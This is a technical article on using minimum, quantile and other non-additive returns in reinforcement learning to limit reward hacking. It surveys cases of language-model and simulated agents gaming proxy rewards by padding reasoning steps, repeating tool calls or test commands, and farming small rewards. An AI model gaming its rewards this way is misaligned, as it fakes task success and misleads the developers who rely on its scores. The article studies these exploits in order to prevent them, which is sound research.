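# Minimum, quantile and other non-additive returns as a defense against reward exploitation in reinforcement learning

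## Rewards, returns and reward exploitation

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn high numerical rewards, by trial and error. It produced many of the best-known game-playing programs, and since about 2022 developers have used it to fine-tune large language models. A run usually yields many rewards, one for each action, and the training method needs a single number to judge the whole run, which is almost always their sum. In a sum, good steps make up for bad ones, and many small rewards can outweigh a few large ones. A program can exploit either property when the rewards don't quite match what the designers want. One possible remedy is to judge the run by its lowest reward instead, or by a quantile such as the median.

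### States, policies and returns

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* is one of the moves available in that state. The agent's *policy* assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. Every action earns a *step reward*, and the *return* is a number computed from all the step rewards in the episode. Training normally aims to raise the expected return, which is the average return over the chance events in the environment and the policy.

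The usual return, as van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, describe it, is a discounted sum:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 1$ the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

Suppose a delivery robot needs three moves to reach a door. The direct route crosses a flower bed and earns step rewards of 4, −1 and 5. A path around the bed earns 2, 2 and 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 4 − 0.9 + 4.05 = 7.15 for the direct route and 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 for the path around the bed.

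The *value function* $V(s)$ gives the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows its policy. For the direct route it is easiest to work backward. Before the last move the value is 5. Before the second move it is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and before the first it is 4 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 7.15, the same figure as before. Each of these lines applies the *Bellman equation*, which Richard Bellman published in 1957:

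$$V(s) = r + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the equation by combining two recursions, one that generates an episode's rewards step by step and one that adds each reward to a discounted sum. The result is a recursion for the value.

To choose well, the agent also needs the value of each action. For the best possible policy, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the standard form:

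$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The expectation accounts for chance in the next state. At the robot's starting point, $Q$ is 7.15 for the flower bed and 5.42 for the path, so the robot drives through the flowers. It doesn't need a record of past rewards for this or any later decision, because the return is a sum and past rewards add the same amount to every option.

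### Proxy rewards and their exploitation

The owner of the flower bed would probably have chosen a reward much lower than −1. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train on a *proxy reward* that stands in for it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives the everyday examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code.

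*Reward exploitation*, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward while true performance stagnates or falls. Definitions differ on whether stagnation counts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts only behavior that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which it defines as a reward the designers would be happy to see a model optimize. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) also includes a higher score with no gain in quality. The wider definition suits this topic better because a policy that pads its work with harmless steps may leave the quality unchanged.

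*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes the training of a search agent, a language model that answers questions using a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The agent earned credit for overlap between its answer and the reference answer, and for grounding, meaning that the answer's words appeared in the passages it retrieved. It lost points for the number of tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. After 500 training updates, the agent exactly matched the reference answer on an average of about 26.8% of held-out questions. After 1,000 updates, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. By then, grounding was about 88% and the agent made roughly one query per question.

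Verma attributes this to four of the five parts, which gave reward whether or not the answer was right and were easier to earn. The run later collapsed. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, but the collapse recurred, which is evidence against the limit being the root cause. Verma also thinks that changing the weights would only have moved the exploit elsewhere. This is an inference from the form of the sum, but a plausible one, because as long as the parts give reward independently, the model can earn some mix of them without a correct answer. The sum is over parts of the reward rather than steps of an episode, so a minimum over steps would not have prevented the exploit.

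Current models differ widely in how often they do such things. In a 25-scenario test by the security startup Gray Swan, rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Rogero finds that more capable models exploit their rewards in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed evidence on whether they do it more often.

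### How reinforcement trains a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the usual way to map this onto the terms above. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text to form the next state. One complete response is one episode.

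A single token is usually too small to judge for quality, so developers often divide a response into reasoning steps, such as the lines of a calculation. For an agent that uses tools, a step is more naturally a turn, which is one message or tool call followed by its result.

A *verifiable reward* comes from checking the final answer against a known solution, or from running a program against tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, consider such rewards transparent and reliable. However, these rewards exist only where someone can define the check, and they give no information about the intermediate steps. Where no check exists, developers train a second model to score whole responses, often on human preferences between pairs of answers. Policies tend to exploit these preference models sooner than verifiable rewards. Baldo and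 colleagues describe a general move from preference models to verifiable rewards, which sustain much longer training.

A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores each reasoning step, given the problem and the steps before it. Liu and colleagues distinguish PRMs that estimate whether a step is correct in itself from PRMs that estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that point. A score of 0.2 can therefore mean that the step contains an error or that the attempt will probably fail, so the meaning of the lowest score in a response depends on the kind of PRM. Models can also exploit PRMs. In several studies that Liu and colleagues survey, models learned to insert many correct but unnecessary steps, or to write extremely few steps, with no gain in accuracy.

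A minimum return needs a reward that scores individual steps. In the standard notation, a verifiable reward is 0 on every token but the last, so the sum over the episode is the score of the final answer. The minimum would be 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. For language models, step scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM).

To turn returns into learning, developers use *policy gradients*. The model writes a response, the response gets a return $R$, and the training algorithm shifts the model's parameters so as to make that response more or less probable. In REINFORCE, the oldest of the algorithms that Liu and colleagues compare, the direction of the shift is

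$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$. The number $b$ is a *baseline*, an estimate of the return one would expect on this prompt anyway. The difference $R - b$ is the *advantage*. If it is positive, every token of the response becomes more probable, and if it is negative, less. In the notation of value functions, which Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, uses, the advantage of an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$: how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average. In practice the objective often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

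Suppose the model answers one problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the returns are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A leave-one-out baseline subtracts the mean of the other three returns from each return, which gives advantages of 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used for mathematical reasoning, subtracts the mean of all four, 0.25, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

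These methods give every token in a response the same advantage, which is crude. Zhang notes that the model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from the AIME mathematics competition. An agent's episode can run to 100 turns or more, and a wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to the return.

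The policy-gradient formula doesn't require $R$ to be a sum, so a developer can use the lowest step reward instead and train as before. Credit assignment becomes more awkward, because one step determines the return but the update still weights every token equally. PURE, a training method based on the minimum, therefore concentrates the credit on the worst step.

### Returns that are not sums

A *non-additive return* combines the step rewards of an episode in some way other than a plain or discounted sum. Without discounting, the alternatives give the following returns for the delivery robot.

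| Return | Through the flower bed (4, −1, 5) | Around it (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 6 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 2 |
| Median | 4 | 2 |
| Maximum | 5 | 2 |
| Minimum | −1 | 2 |

The robot goes around the flowers only when the return is the minimum. The step rewards are the same in every row, including the −1 that was too small a penalty to keep the robot out of the flower bed when the rewards were summed. Tang and colleagues make the same point with a toy environment in which the best of three policies depends on the choice of return. They note that the maximum suits drug discovery, which looks for the single best compound, and the minimum suits network routing, where the slowest link limits the whole connection.

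An old objection to non-additive returns is the *reward hypothesis* that any goal can be expressed as a sum of rewards, which van Hasselt and colleagues cite from the textbook by Sutton and Barto. Tang and colleagues reply that many important objectives do not fit that form. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the hypothesis lets the designer choose the rewards, whereas Tang and colleagues hold them fixed. The rewards can be rewritten so that their sum equals a minimum, but *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the state must then carry information about past rewards. Once the robot has crossed the flower bed, its minimum cannot rise above −1, so any last move that earns −1 or more is as good as any other. On the path around, a last move that earned 1 instead of 2 would lower the minimum. The best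 action can therefore depend on what has already happened, which cannot be determined from the robot's position alone.

### Steps, episodes and reward models

"Worst case" can refer to three quite different calculations, and it is easy to take evidence about one of them for evidence about another.

The returns in the table are a minimum or quantile *over the steps of one episode*. With the minimum, rewards of 4, −1 and 5 give a return of −1. Training then raises the expected value of this return.

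A designer can also take a minimum or quantile over the distribution of episodes. Each episode keeps its own return, which may be an ordinary sum, and only the way the designer summarizes these returns changes. Suppose one policy has a return of 8 in nine episodes out of ten and −2 in the tenth, while another always has a return of 6. The first policy has the higher mean, 7 against 6, but the lower mean over the worst tenth of episodes, −2 against 6. The mean over the worst tenth is a *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, one of several *risk measures* that can replace the ordinary mean. CVaR protects against bad episodes, but an episode with one terrible step still counts as good if the other steps make up for it.

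Finally, a designer can take the minimum over several reward models. If three models score the same response 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a cautious designer would use the 0.3, because the two high scores could be errors that the policy has learned to trigger. Liu and colleagues report that combining reward models makes it harder for a policy to exploit all of them at once, but does not eliminate reward hacking.

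Taking a minimum or quantile over steps or episodes changes the return objective, which the policy is trained to maximize. Taking it over reward models changes only the reward estimate, so the 0.3 can then go into either a sum or a minimum. A designer could use all three together, and each addresses a different weakness.

Some exploits depend on the rewards themselves, so changing how those rewards are combined cannot prevent them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers with those words higher than answers to the same problem without them. If an answer has only one score, its sum and its minimum are the same, so using the minimum would not remove this preference. Other exploits, such as padding, depend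 on how the rewards are combined. An unnecessary step with a score of 0.9 adds 0.9 to a sum, but it cannot raise a minimum that already stands at 0.7.

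## What a policy can gain from a sum or an average of rewards

Padding is one of several ways to raise a return without doing better work. Real exploits often mix the following four, and a return that blocks one may leave another open.

- *Repetition* is collecting the same reward again, for example by undoing a step and redoing it.
- *Lengthening* is adding new steps that each earn a little. A rule that pays for each event only once stops repetition but not lengthening.
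- *Compensation* is leaving a bad step in place and outweighing it with good ones.
- *Dilution* is adding easy steps to pull up an average while the hard steps stay as they were.

### Three responses under four returns

Suppose a PRM gives each step a score between −1 and 1, and a model writes three responses to the same problem. Response A solves it in four steps, each scored 0.6. Response B has ten padding steps scored 0.5 and one wrong step scored −0.8. Response C repeats the same step, scored 0.6, twenty times and gets no further.

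| Response | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four correct steps | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: ten padding steps and one wrong step | 4.2 | 0.38 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| C: one step written twenty times | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The sum ranks A last, although it is the only response that solves the problem. B's padding raises its sum by 5 and its error lowers it by 0.8, while C collects 0.6 twenty times. The other returns rank A above B and level with C. With A and C tied, repetition no longer gains anything, but a policy that already writes like C would need some other reward, such as a check of the final answer, to change.

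Discounting reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, A's return is 2.06 and C's is 5.27. If a policy keeps collecting a reward $x$ at every step, its return approaches $x/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10x$ here.

The mean is open to dilution. With $n$ padding steps of score $e$ and one wrong step of score $w$, it is

$$\frac{ne + w}{n + 1}$$

and this approaches $e$ as $n$ grows. Padding at 0.5 can therefore never lift B to A's 0.6. If the PRM gave padding a score of 0.7, though, fifteen padding steps would be enough to overtake A. This is a realistic worry, because a PRM that judges correctness has every reason to give a trivial true statement a high score.

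### Properties that block the exploits

*Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) calls a function *idempotent* if it returns the common value when all its inputs are equal. Given twenty scores of 0.6, the mean, minimum and maximum all return 0.6, but the sum returns 12, so it is not idempotent.

The mean is idempotent, meaning that the mean of equal rewards is that same reward, but a policy can still change the mean of a mixed sequence by repeating one of its rewards. Rewards of −0.8 and 0.5 have a mean of −0.15, and repeating the 0.5 raises it to 0.07. Repeating a reward doesn't change the minimum or maximum because they are also *associative*, meaning that the grouping of the inputs makes no difference. Grouping a duplicate with its original reduces the pair to a single value, so the result stays the same. The mean isn't associative, because an average of averages depends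 on the grouping.

*No compensation* means that a high reward cannot make up for a low one. Marichal calls the strict version *conjunctive*, meaning that the result never exceeds the lowest input and so can be high only if every input is high. The minimum has this property. The mean is only *internal* (it lies between the lowest and highest inputs), and Marichal notes that good scores can offset bad ones in such functions.

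A third useful property is that the return stays within the range of the step rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, the paper that introduced PURE, point out that the range of a summed value grows with the number of steps, while the range of a minimum stays that of the reward itself. They blame the sum for a model that learned to write only thinking steps and never a solution. A bounded range limits what a policy can gain from extra steps but doesn't bring the gain to zero, since a mean is also bounded and a policy can still raise it by adding steps.

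Two other returns are common with PRMs. The *product* multiplies the scores and makes sense only if they lie between 0 and 1, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. The *last-step score* is the PRM's score for the final step, so earlier steps matter only to the extent that they affect that score.

| Return | Idempotent | No compensation | Within the range of step rewards | Exploits that can still pay |
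|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | No | No | Repetition, lengthening, compensation |
| Mean | Yes | No | Yes | Dilution, compensation, repetition of above-average steps |
| Minimum | Yes | Yes | Yes | None of the four |
| Maximum | Yes | No | Yes | Compensation, lengthening |
| Product (scores from 0 to 1) | No | Yes | Yes | None of the four |
| Last-step score | Yes | No | Yes | Compensation, by ending on a good step |

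The product is not idempotent, but a policy can't exploit this by repeating a score below 1, because repetition lowers the product. However, it also heavily penalizes solutions that legitimately need many steps. Four steps scored 0.9 each have a product of 0.66, and twenty such steps have a product of 0.12.

A policy can raise the expected maximum by taking more steps, because each extra step is another chance at a high score. If step scores were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected maximum of $n$ steps would be $n/(n+1)$, or 0.8 for four steps and about 0.95 for twenty.

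Whether a sum favors long or short responses also depends partly on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale. Adding a constant $c$ to every step reward adds $c$ to the mean, minimum and maximum, but $nc$ to the sum over $n$ steps. If the designer subtracts 0.7 from every step, the sums become −0.4 for A, −3.5 for B and −2 for C. A now ranks first, but a one-step response with a reward of −0.1 would beat it, so the policy can gain by writing as little as possible.

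The entries for the minimum hold only without discounting. Tang and colleagues define a discounted minimum as the lowest of $r_1, \gamma r_2, \gamma^2 r_3, \ldots$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return for C's twenty steps falls from 0.6 to 0.08, so the return is no longer idempotent. Discounting also reduces the penalty for late errors. B's wrong step counts as −0.8 if it comes first but −0.28 after all ten padding steps, so padding raises the return again.

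### A simulated worker that collected near misses

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) compared a sum of rewards with a maximum on the same task. They trained a simulated worker to get hit by a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory and has to avoid people. They wanted collisions because each one exposes a flaw in the robot's controls. At each moment the worker chose a walking speed and a turning rate.

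The reward came from a risk score. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds. If the robot was moving but not touching the worker, the score was $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between them, so a near miss never scored more than 1. Otherwise, the score was 0.

With the *accumulated* reward, the worker received the risk score at every time step and the training algorithm maximized the discounted sum. With the *maximum* reward, the worker received only the highest risk score of the episode, at the last time step. As a baseline, a third worker walked at random but avoided walls and other fixed obstacles. Huck and colleagues combined these three methods with three starting positions and three settings of the robot's laser scanner: off, a 1.25-meter radius and a 2-meter radius. They ran each of the 27 configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 81 runs of up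 to 20,000 episodes each.

The scanner stops the robot when someone enters its field. Under the accumulated reward, the worker frequently learned to walk in front of the robot, set off a safety stop, step out so that the robot would start again, and repeat this until the 30-second limit. A collision earned a reward at least 100 times as large as any single near miss, but it also ended the episode, so the worker could collect no more small rewards. In some cases the behavior stalled the simulations completely. Huck and colleagues then added a rule that ended an episode if the worker spent a long time in the scanner field without a collision, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

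They found no reward exploitation in the runs with the maximum reward. A second near miss raises the maximum only if it is more dangerous than the first, so the worker had no reason to go around again. The average runtime was 18.6% to 60.8% lower than with the accumulated reward, depending on the starting position and scanner setting. In the best case, it fell from 50 hours and 16 minutes to 19 hours and 41 minutes.

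The runtimes are weaker evidence than the behavior, because they also fell by 18.6% to 29.2% with the scanner off. The worker couldn't trigger scanner stops in those runs, so some of the saving must have another source. The tests did improve with the maximum reward, which produced more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, compared with 19 for the accumulated reward, and found slightly more kinds of collision.

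Huck and colleagues stress that they studied a single robot controller and don't claim that their findings hold in general. They also call their risk score a simplified heuristic. The maximum matched the aim of their task, because a safety test succeeds if it finds one worst moment, and the highest risk score measures that moment. The result may not carry over to proofs or tool-using sessions, where one good step isn't enough to succeed.

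*Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) reports the same kind of repetition in gridworld agents whose rewards depended on internal needs that build up over time, including needs to grasp, to explore and to open things. Some agents learned to pick up an object, drop it and pick it up again. None of the 40 runs at the two slowest growth rates farmed the reward this way, but 18 of 20 did at a rate of 1/30. At a still faster rate, recorded farming policies averaged between 137 and 184 pick-up attempts. The need to grasp stayed low, while the needs to explore and to open things stayed close to their maximum. The paper describes these rewards as bounded, but limiting each reward doesn't help much if the agent can collect it again a moment later.

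### Farmed rewards in language-model agents

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a language model trained on PRM scores could reach a very high return by repeating unnecessary reasoning steps, much like response C. One of the paper's remedies keeps the sum but replaces each score with the difference between neighboring scores, which is a telescoping reward.

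More recent cases come from agents that use tools, and some don't involve a sum. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with calls to databases and calculators. Each question came with a reference list of calls, 3.15 on average. One version of the reward was the *recall*, the share of the reference calls that the model made. After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question. About half of them repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of episodes it ran out of its call budget without giving an answer.

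Recall cannot exceed 1, and repeating a reference call doesn't raise it. The policy can exploit this reward by making more calls, as it could with a maximum. Each further call might match something on the reference list, and a call that matches nothing doesn't lower the reward. The repeated calls were probably a by-product of this lack of a penalty.

Dariani and colleagues fixed this by including *precision*, the share of the model's calls that were on the list. They combined precision $p$ and recall $r$ in an F1 score:

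$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

With three rewards of this type, the model made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always finished. F1 is a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average does. The recall-trained model had a tool recall of 98.25% and a precision of 19.7%, which give an ordinary average of 59% but an F1 of 33%. The fix therefore limits how far a high score can make up for a low one, but it does so between two measures of a whole episode, not between the episode's steps.

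*ASTRA* (2026) reports a similar comparison for agents that solve tasks with several sub-tasks. It defines recall as the fraction of sub-tasks solved and precision as the number of solved sub-tasks divided by the number of tool calls. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. When they rewarded precision alone, the agents sharply cut their tool calls. Rewarding F1, the harmonic mean of the two, kept training stable. An agent that solves all four sub-tasks of a task has an F1 of 0.67 if it makes 8 calls and 0.18 if it makes 40.

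In other cases the agent repeats something because a judge keeps approving it. *VAGEN* (2025) trained vision-language agents partly on the quality of their reasoning about what they saw. The agents learned to reuse sentences that had earned high rewards, even where they didn't fit the situation. The researchers then tracked the most frequent sentences and penalized responses that were both repetitive and wrong. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) rewards programming agents that fix an error and try again, but an agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times.

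A minimum would not help with either exploit if the judge gave every copy a high score. *Lean4AgenticRL* instead gives each tool call an additional reward of −1 if it matches a suspicious pattern, such as consecutive repetition or a command that does nothing, and 0 otherwise. Because this reward is never positive, making more calls cannot increase its sum. Other rewards can still outweigh the penalties.

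### Step inflation under an average

An average looks like a natural cure for lengthening, and Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had the chance to see what a policy does with one. They trained a PRM that explains its view of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. One of their rewards, for responses in a valid format, was

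$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are marked correct and $y$ is 1 if the verdict is favorable and 0 if not.

The model started splitting simple operations into many small steps, and the mean number of steps rose during training. In one example that Rahman and colleagues print, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Both solutions reach the answer 70, but the later one uses nine steps for an introduction and conversions that took two before. Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of using the PRM's judgments, and this one gave the lowest test accuracy.

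Splitting a solution into more steps raises the reward only slightly. If the PRM marks one step wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises $k/n$ from 0.947 to 0.974 and the reward by about 0.01. GRPO may have magnified this gain. When all the attempts at a problem get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the step fraction, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn a difference of 0.01 into an advantage as large as a much bigger difference would give.

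Another of the rewards kept a positive advantage only on steps marked correct and a negative one only on steps marked incorrect. Without an extra penalty on steps, the number of steps kept growing under this reward too. The PRM judged the long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps as wrong. This would also be a problem for a minimum return, because a minimum can only reflect errors that the PRM catches.

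Dividing by the number of steps can also push a policy toward fewer steps. A third reward gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, then compared that value with those of the steps in all the other solutions. The model learned to put its entire solution into a single step, which earned 1 instead of a fraction. In *Beyond Token Length* (2025), a reward penalized correct solutions for using more steps than the shortest correct one, and the model began to merge several steps into one paragraph. In both cases the policy decided where a step ended, so it could manipulate any return that depended on the number of steps.

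### Evidence from ranking finished responses

Researchers have compared these returns more often for *best-of-N* selection than for training. The model writes N responses, the PRM scores their steps, and a formula combines each response's step scores into one number, which is used to pick the best response. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses the minimum, the average and the last-step score. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared the product, minimum, maximum and mean on two sets of mathematics problems. The maximum did poorly, which fits the reasoning above, since one good step is weak evidence about errors elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers chose the minimum, arguing that a single error invalidates a proof.

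The best way to turn step scores into a single score also depends on the kind of process reward model (PRM). *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the last-step score clearly beats the product and minimum for PRMs that estimate the chance of success, because the last estimate already reflects the whole solution. The product and minimum did better for PRMs trained on human or model judgments of each step.

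The mean's good results in these tests are weak evidence of how it would perform in training. Best-of-N selection ranks responses that the model has already written, so the model never learns which habits raise its score. ScalePRM's step average failed only after many rounds of such learning. Cheng and colleagues point out that researchers typically rank responses by their lowest step score but train models on the sum.

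## The minimum return and its Bellman equation

A minimum blocks repetition, lengthening, compensation and dilution, but that only helps if an agent can learn to maximize it. The goal is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_T)\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. The ordinary Bellman equation adds each reward to the value of the next state, so it doesn't apply here. The obvious fix is to replace the plus sign with a minimum. This works if the process is *deterministic*, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same reward and the same next state. Under chance it can fail.

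### The equation without chance

The minimum of a list is the lower of its first entry and the minimum of the rest:

$$\min(r_1, \dots, r_T) = \min\big(r_1, \min(r_2, \dots, r_T)\big)$$

Suppose an action earns $r(s,a)$ and leads to the state $s'$, from which the best achievable minimum is $V(s')$. A continuation with a higher minimum can never lower the overall minimum, so the agent loses nothing by choosing the best continuation. This gives

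$$V(s) = \max_a \min\big(r(s,a), V(s')\big)$$

The end of the episode gets the value $+\infty$ so it never counts as the minimum. On the delivery robot's direct route, with rewards of 4, −1 and 5, the value is 5 before the last move, min(−1, 5) = −1 before the second and min(4, −1) = −1 before the first. The path around the bed has a value of 2, so the robot takes that path.

In a deterministic environment, the robot doesn't need to remember its past rewards to act optimally. If its lowest reward so far is $h$ and its future minimum is $x$, the return is $\min(h, x)$, and raising $x$ never lowers the return. After a reward of −1, many last moves are equally good, but the one with the highest future minimum is always among the best.

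Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, work out when this kind of substitution is safe. They start from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience, and replace its sum with a general operation $g$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow g\big(r,\ \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

For the minimum return, $g(x,y) = \min(x,y)$. Cui and Yu prove that repeated updates converge to a single set of values from any starting guess if $\gamma$ is below 1 and

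$$|g(x,y) - g(x,z)| \le |y - z|$$

If two guesses differ by at most $D$ in any entry, their highest next-action values also differ by at most $D$, and multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces this bound to $\gamma D$. The condition prevents $g$ from widening the gap. Each round therefore multiplies the bound on the gap by $\gamma$, so all guesses approach the same values.

The resulting policy is optimal if the process is also deterministic and $y \ge z$ implies $g(x,y) \ge g(x,z)$. The minimum and maximum satisfy both conditions on $g$. So does the harmonic mean, if all rewards are positive and the number of steps is fixed. Only optimality requires a deterministic process, so in a random environment the updates can converge to values that produce the wrong policy.

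With $\gamma$ below 1, "optimal" refers to the discounted minimum, in which later rewards shrink toward 0. Cui and Yu use this to postpone failures. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, they gave a reward of −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, every fall would give a return of −1, however long the pole had stayed up. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a later fall gives a return closer to 0. Over six random seeds, this agent learned about as fast as one trained on the usual sum, with a reward for every moment the pole stayed up. In the Atari game Breakout, with a penalty for missing the ball, the minimum agent learned slightly more slowly and scored slightly lower. Cui and Yu suggest that it kept the ball in play without learning to hit bricks efficiently.

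Discounting suits tasks where a late failure really is better than an early one, which isn't true of a proof.

### Routing by the slowest link

Cui and Yu's main application is network routing, with the rate of each link as its step reward. Their example network has a source $s$, a destination $t$ and four nodes in between. Working backward from the destination gives these values:

| Node | Options | Value |
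|---|---|---|
| $d$ | to $t$: 5 | 5 |
| $c$ | to $t$: 3; to $d$: min(4, 5) = 4 | 4 |
| $a$ | to $c$: min(8, 4) = 4; to $d$: min(5, 5) = 5 | 5 |
| $b$ | to $a$: min(7, 5) = 5; to $c$: min(9, 4) = 4; to $d$: min(3, 5) = 3 | 5 |
| $s$ | to $a$: min(4, 5) = 4; to $b$: min(6, 5) = 5 | 5 |

The best route is $s \to b \to a \to d \to t$, which supports a rate of 5. Maximizing the sum selects $s \to b \to a \to c \to d \to t$, because the detour through $c$ replaces a link of 5 with links of 8 and 4. This raises the total from 23 to 30 but lowers the rate to 4. Cui and Yu set $\gamma = 1$ here, a case their convergence theorem doesn't cover. The updates converge anyway because this network has no loops, so each value settles once the values after it have settled.

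They also simulated wireless networks in a square kilometer, with three connections sharing eight frequency bands. One agent per connection chose the next node and the band. On 1,000 new networks, the three training methods gave these averages:

| Training method | Links per connection | Slowest link (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, updated step by step | 13.0 | 1.76 |
| Minimum, learned from whole episodes | 13.8 | 1.42 |
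| Sum | 31.2 | 0.21 |

The agents trained on the sum exploited it by lengthening their connections. Every link has a positive rate, so they strung together many short links, and the extra transmissions interfered with one another. This demonstrates the exploit clearly, but the exploit is easy to avoid here because nobody would judge a connection by the total of its link rates. The rates were also calculated exactly, whereas a process reward model (PRM) can misjudge a step.

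The gap between the two minimum methods comes instead from how they handle exploration. An exploring agent often picks a terrible link at random, and that link sets the minimum for the whole episode. Learning from whole episodes uses this minimum unchanged. The step-by-step update uses the best action the agent currently knows for the rest of the route, so one random mistake affects it less. The optimality theorem doesn't apply to this experiment because the agents could see only part of the network.

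### What chance changes

The average of a sum can be computed from the averages of its terms, since $\mathbb{E}[r + X] = r + \mathbb{E}[X]$, but the average of a minimum generally cannot. Suppose the current reward is 1 and the minimum of the later rewards, $X$, is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The return is then 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. The Bellman update uses only the average of $X$, which is 1, so it computes $\min(1, 1) = 1$ instead.

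The error always goes in the same direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(r, X)] \le \min(r, \mathbb{E}[X])$$

A low $X$ lowers the return in full, but a high $X$ can't raise it above $r$. In the stored average, however, high outcomes still make up for low ones, which the minimum was supposed to prevent. As a result, the agent becomes too optimistic about actions that occasionally go badly wrong.

Chance also makes past rewards matter. Nägele, Olle and colleagues give a two-step example in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*. In the first step, the agent has only one action, which pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second, it chooses between $a_0$ and $a_1$. Action $a_1$ pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The action values in the paper's appendix imply that $a_0$ always pays 0. The expected minimum of the two rewards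 is then:

| First reward | Choose $a_0$ | Choose $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | min(1, 0) = 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 |
| −1 | min(−1, 0) = −1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.1 |

After a 1, the agent should gamble on $a_1$, because $a_0$ would lower the minimum to 0. After a −1, $a_0$ is better, because it leaves the minimum at −1, while $a_1$ could lower it further. An agent that remembers the first reward gets 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.15 on average. Without memory, always choosing $a_1$ gives −0.2, always choosing $a_0$ gives −0.5, and mixing them at random gives something in between.

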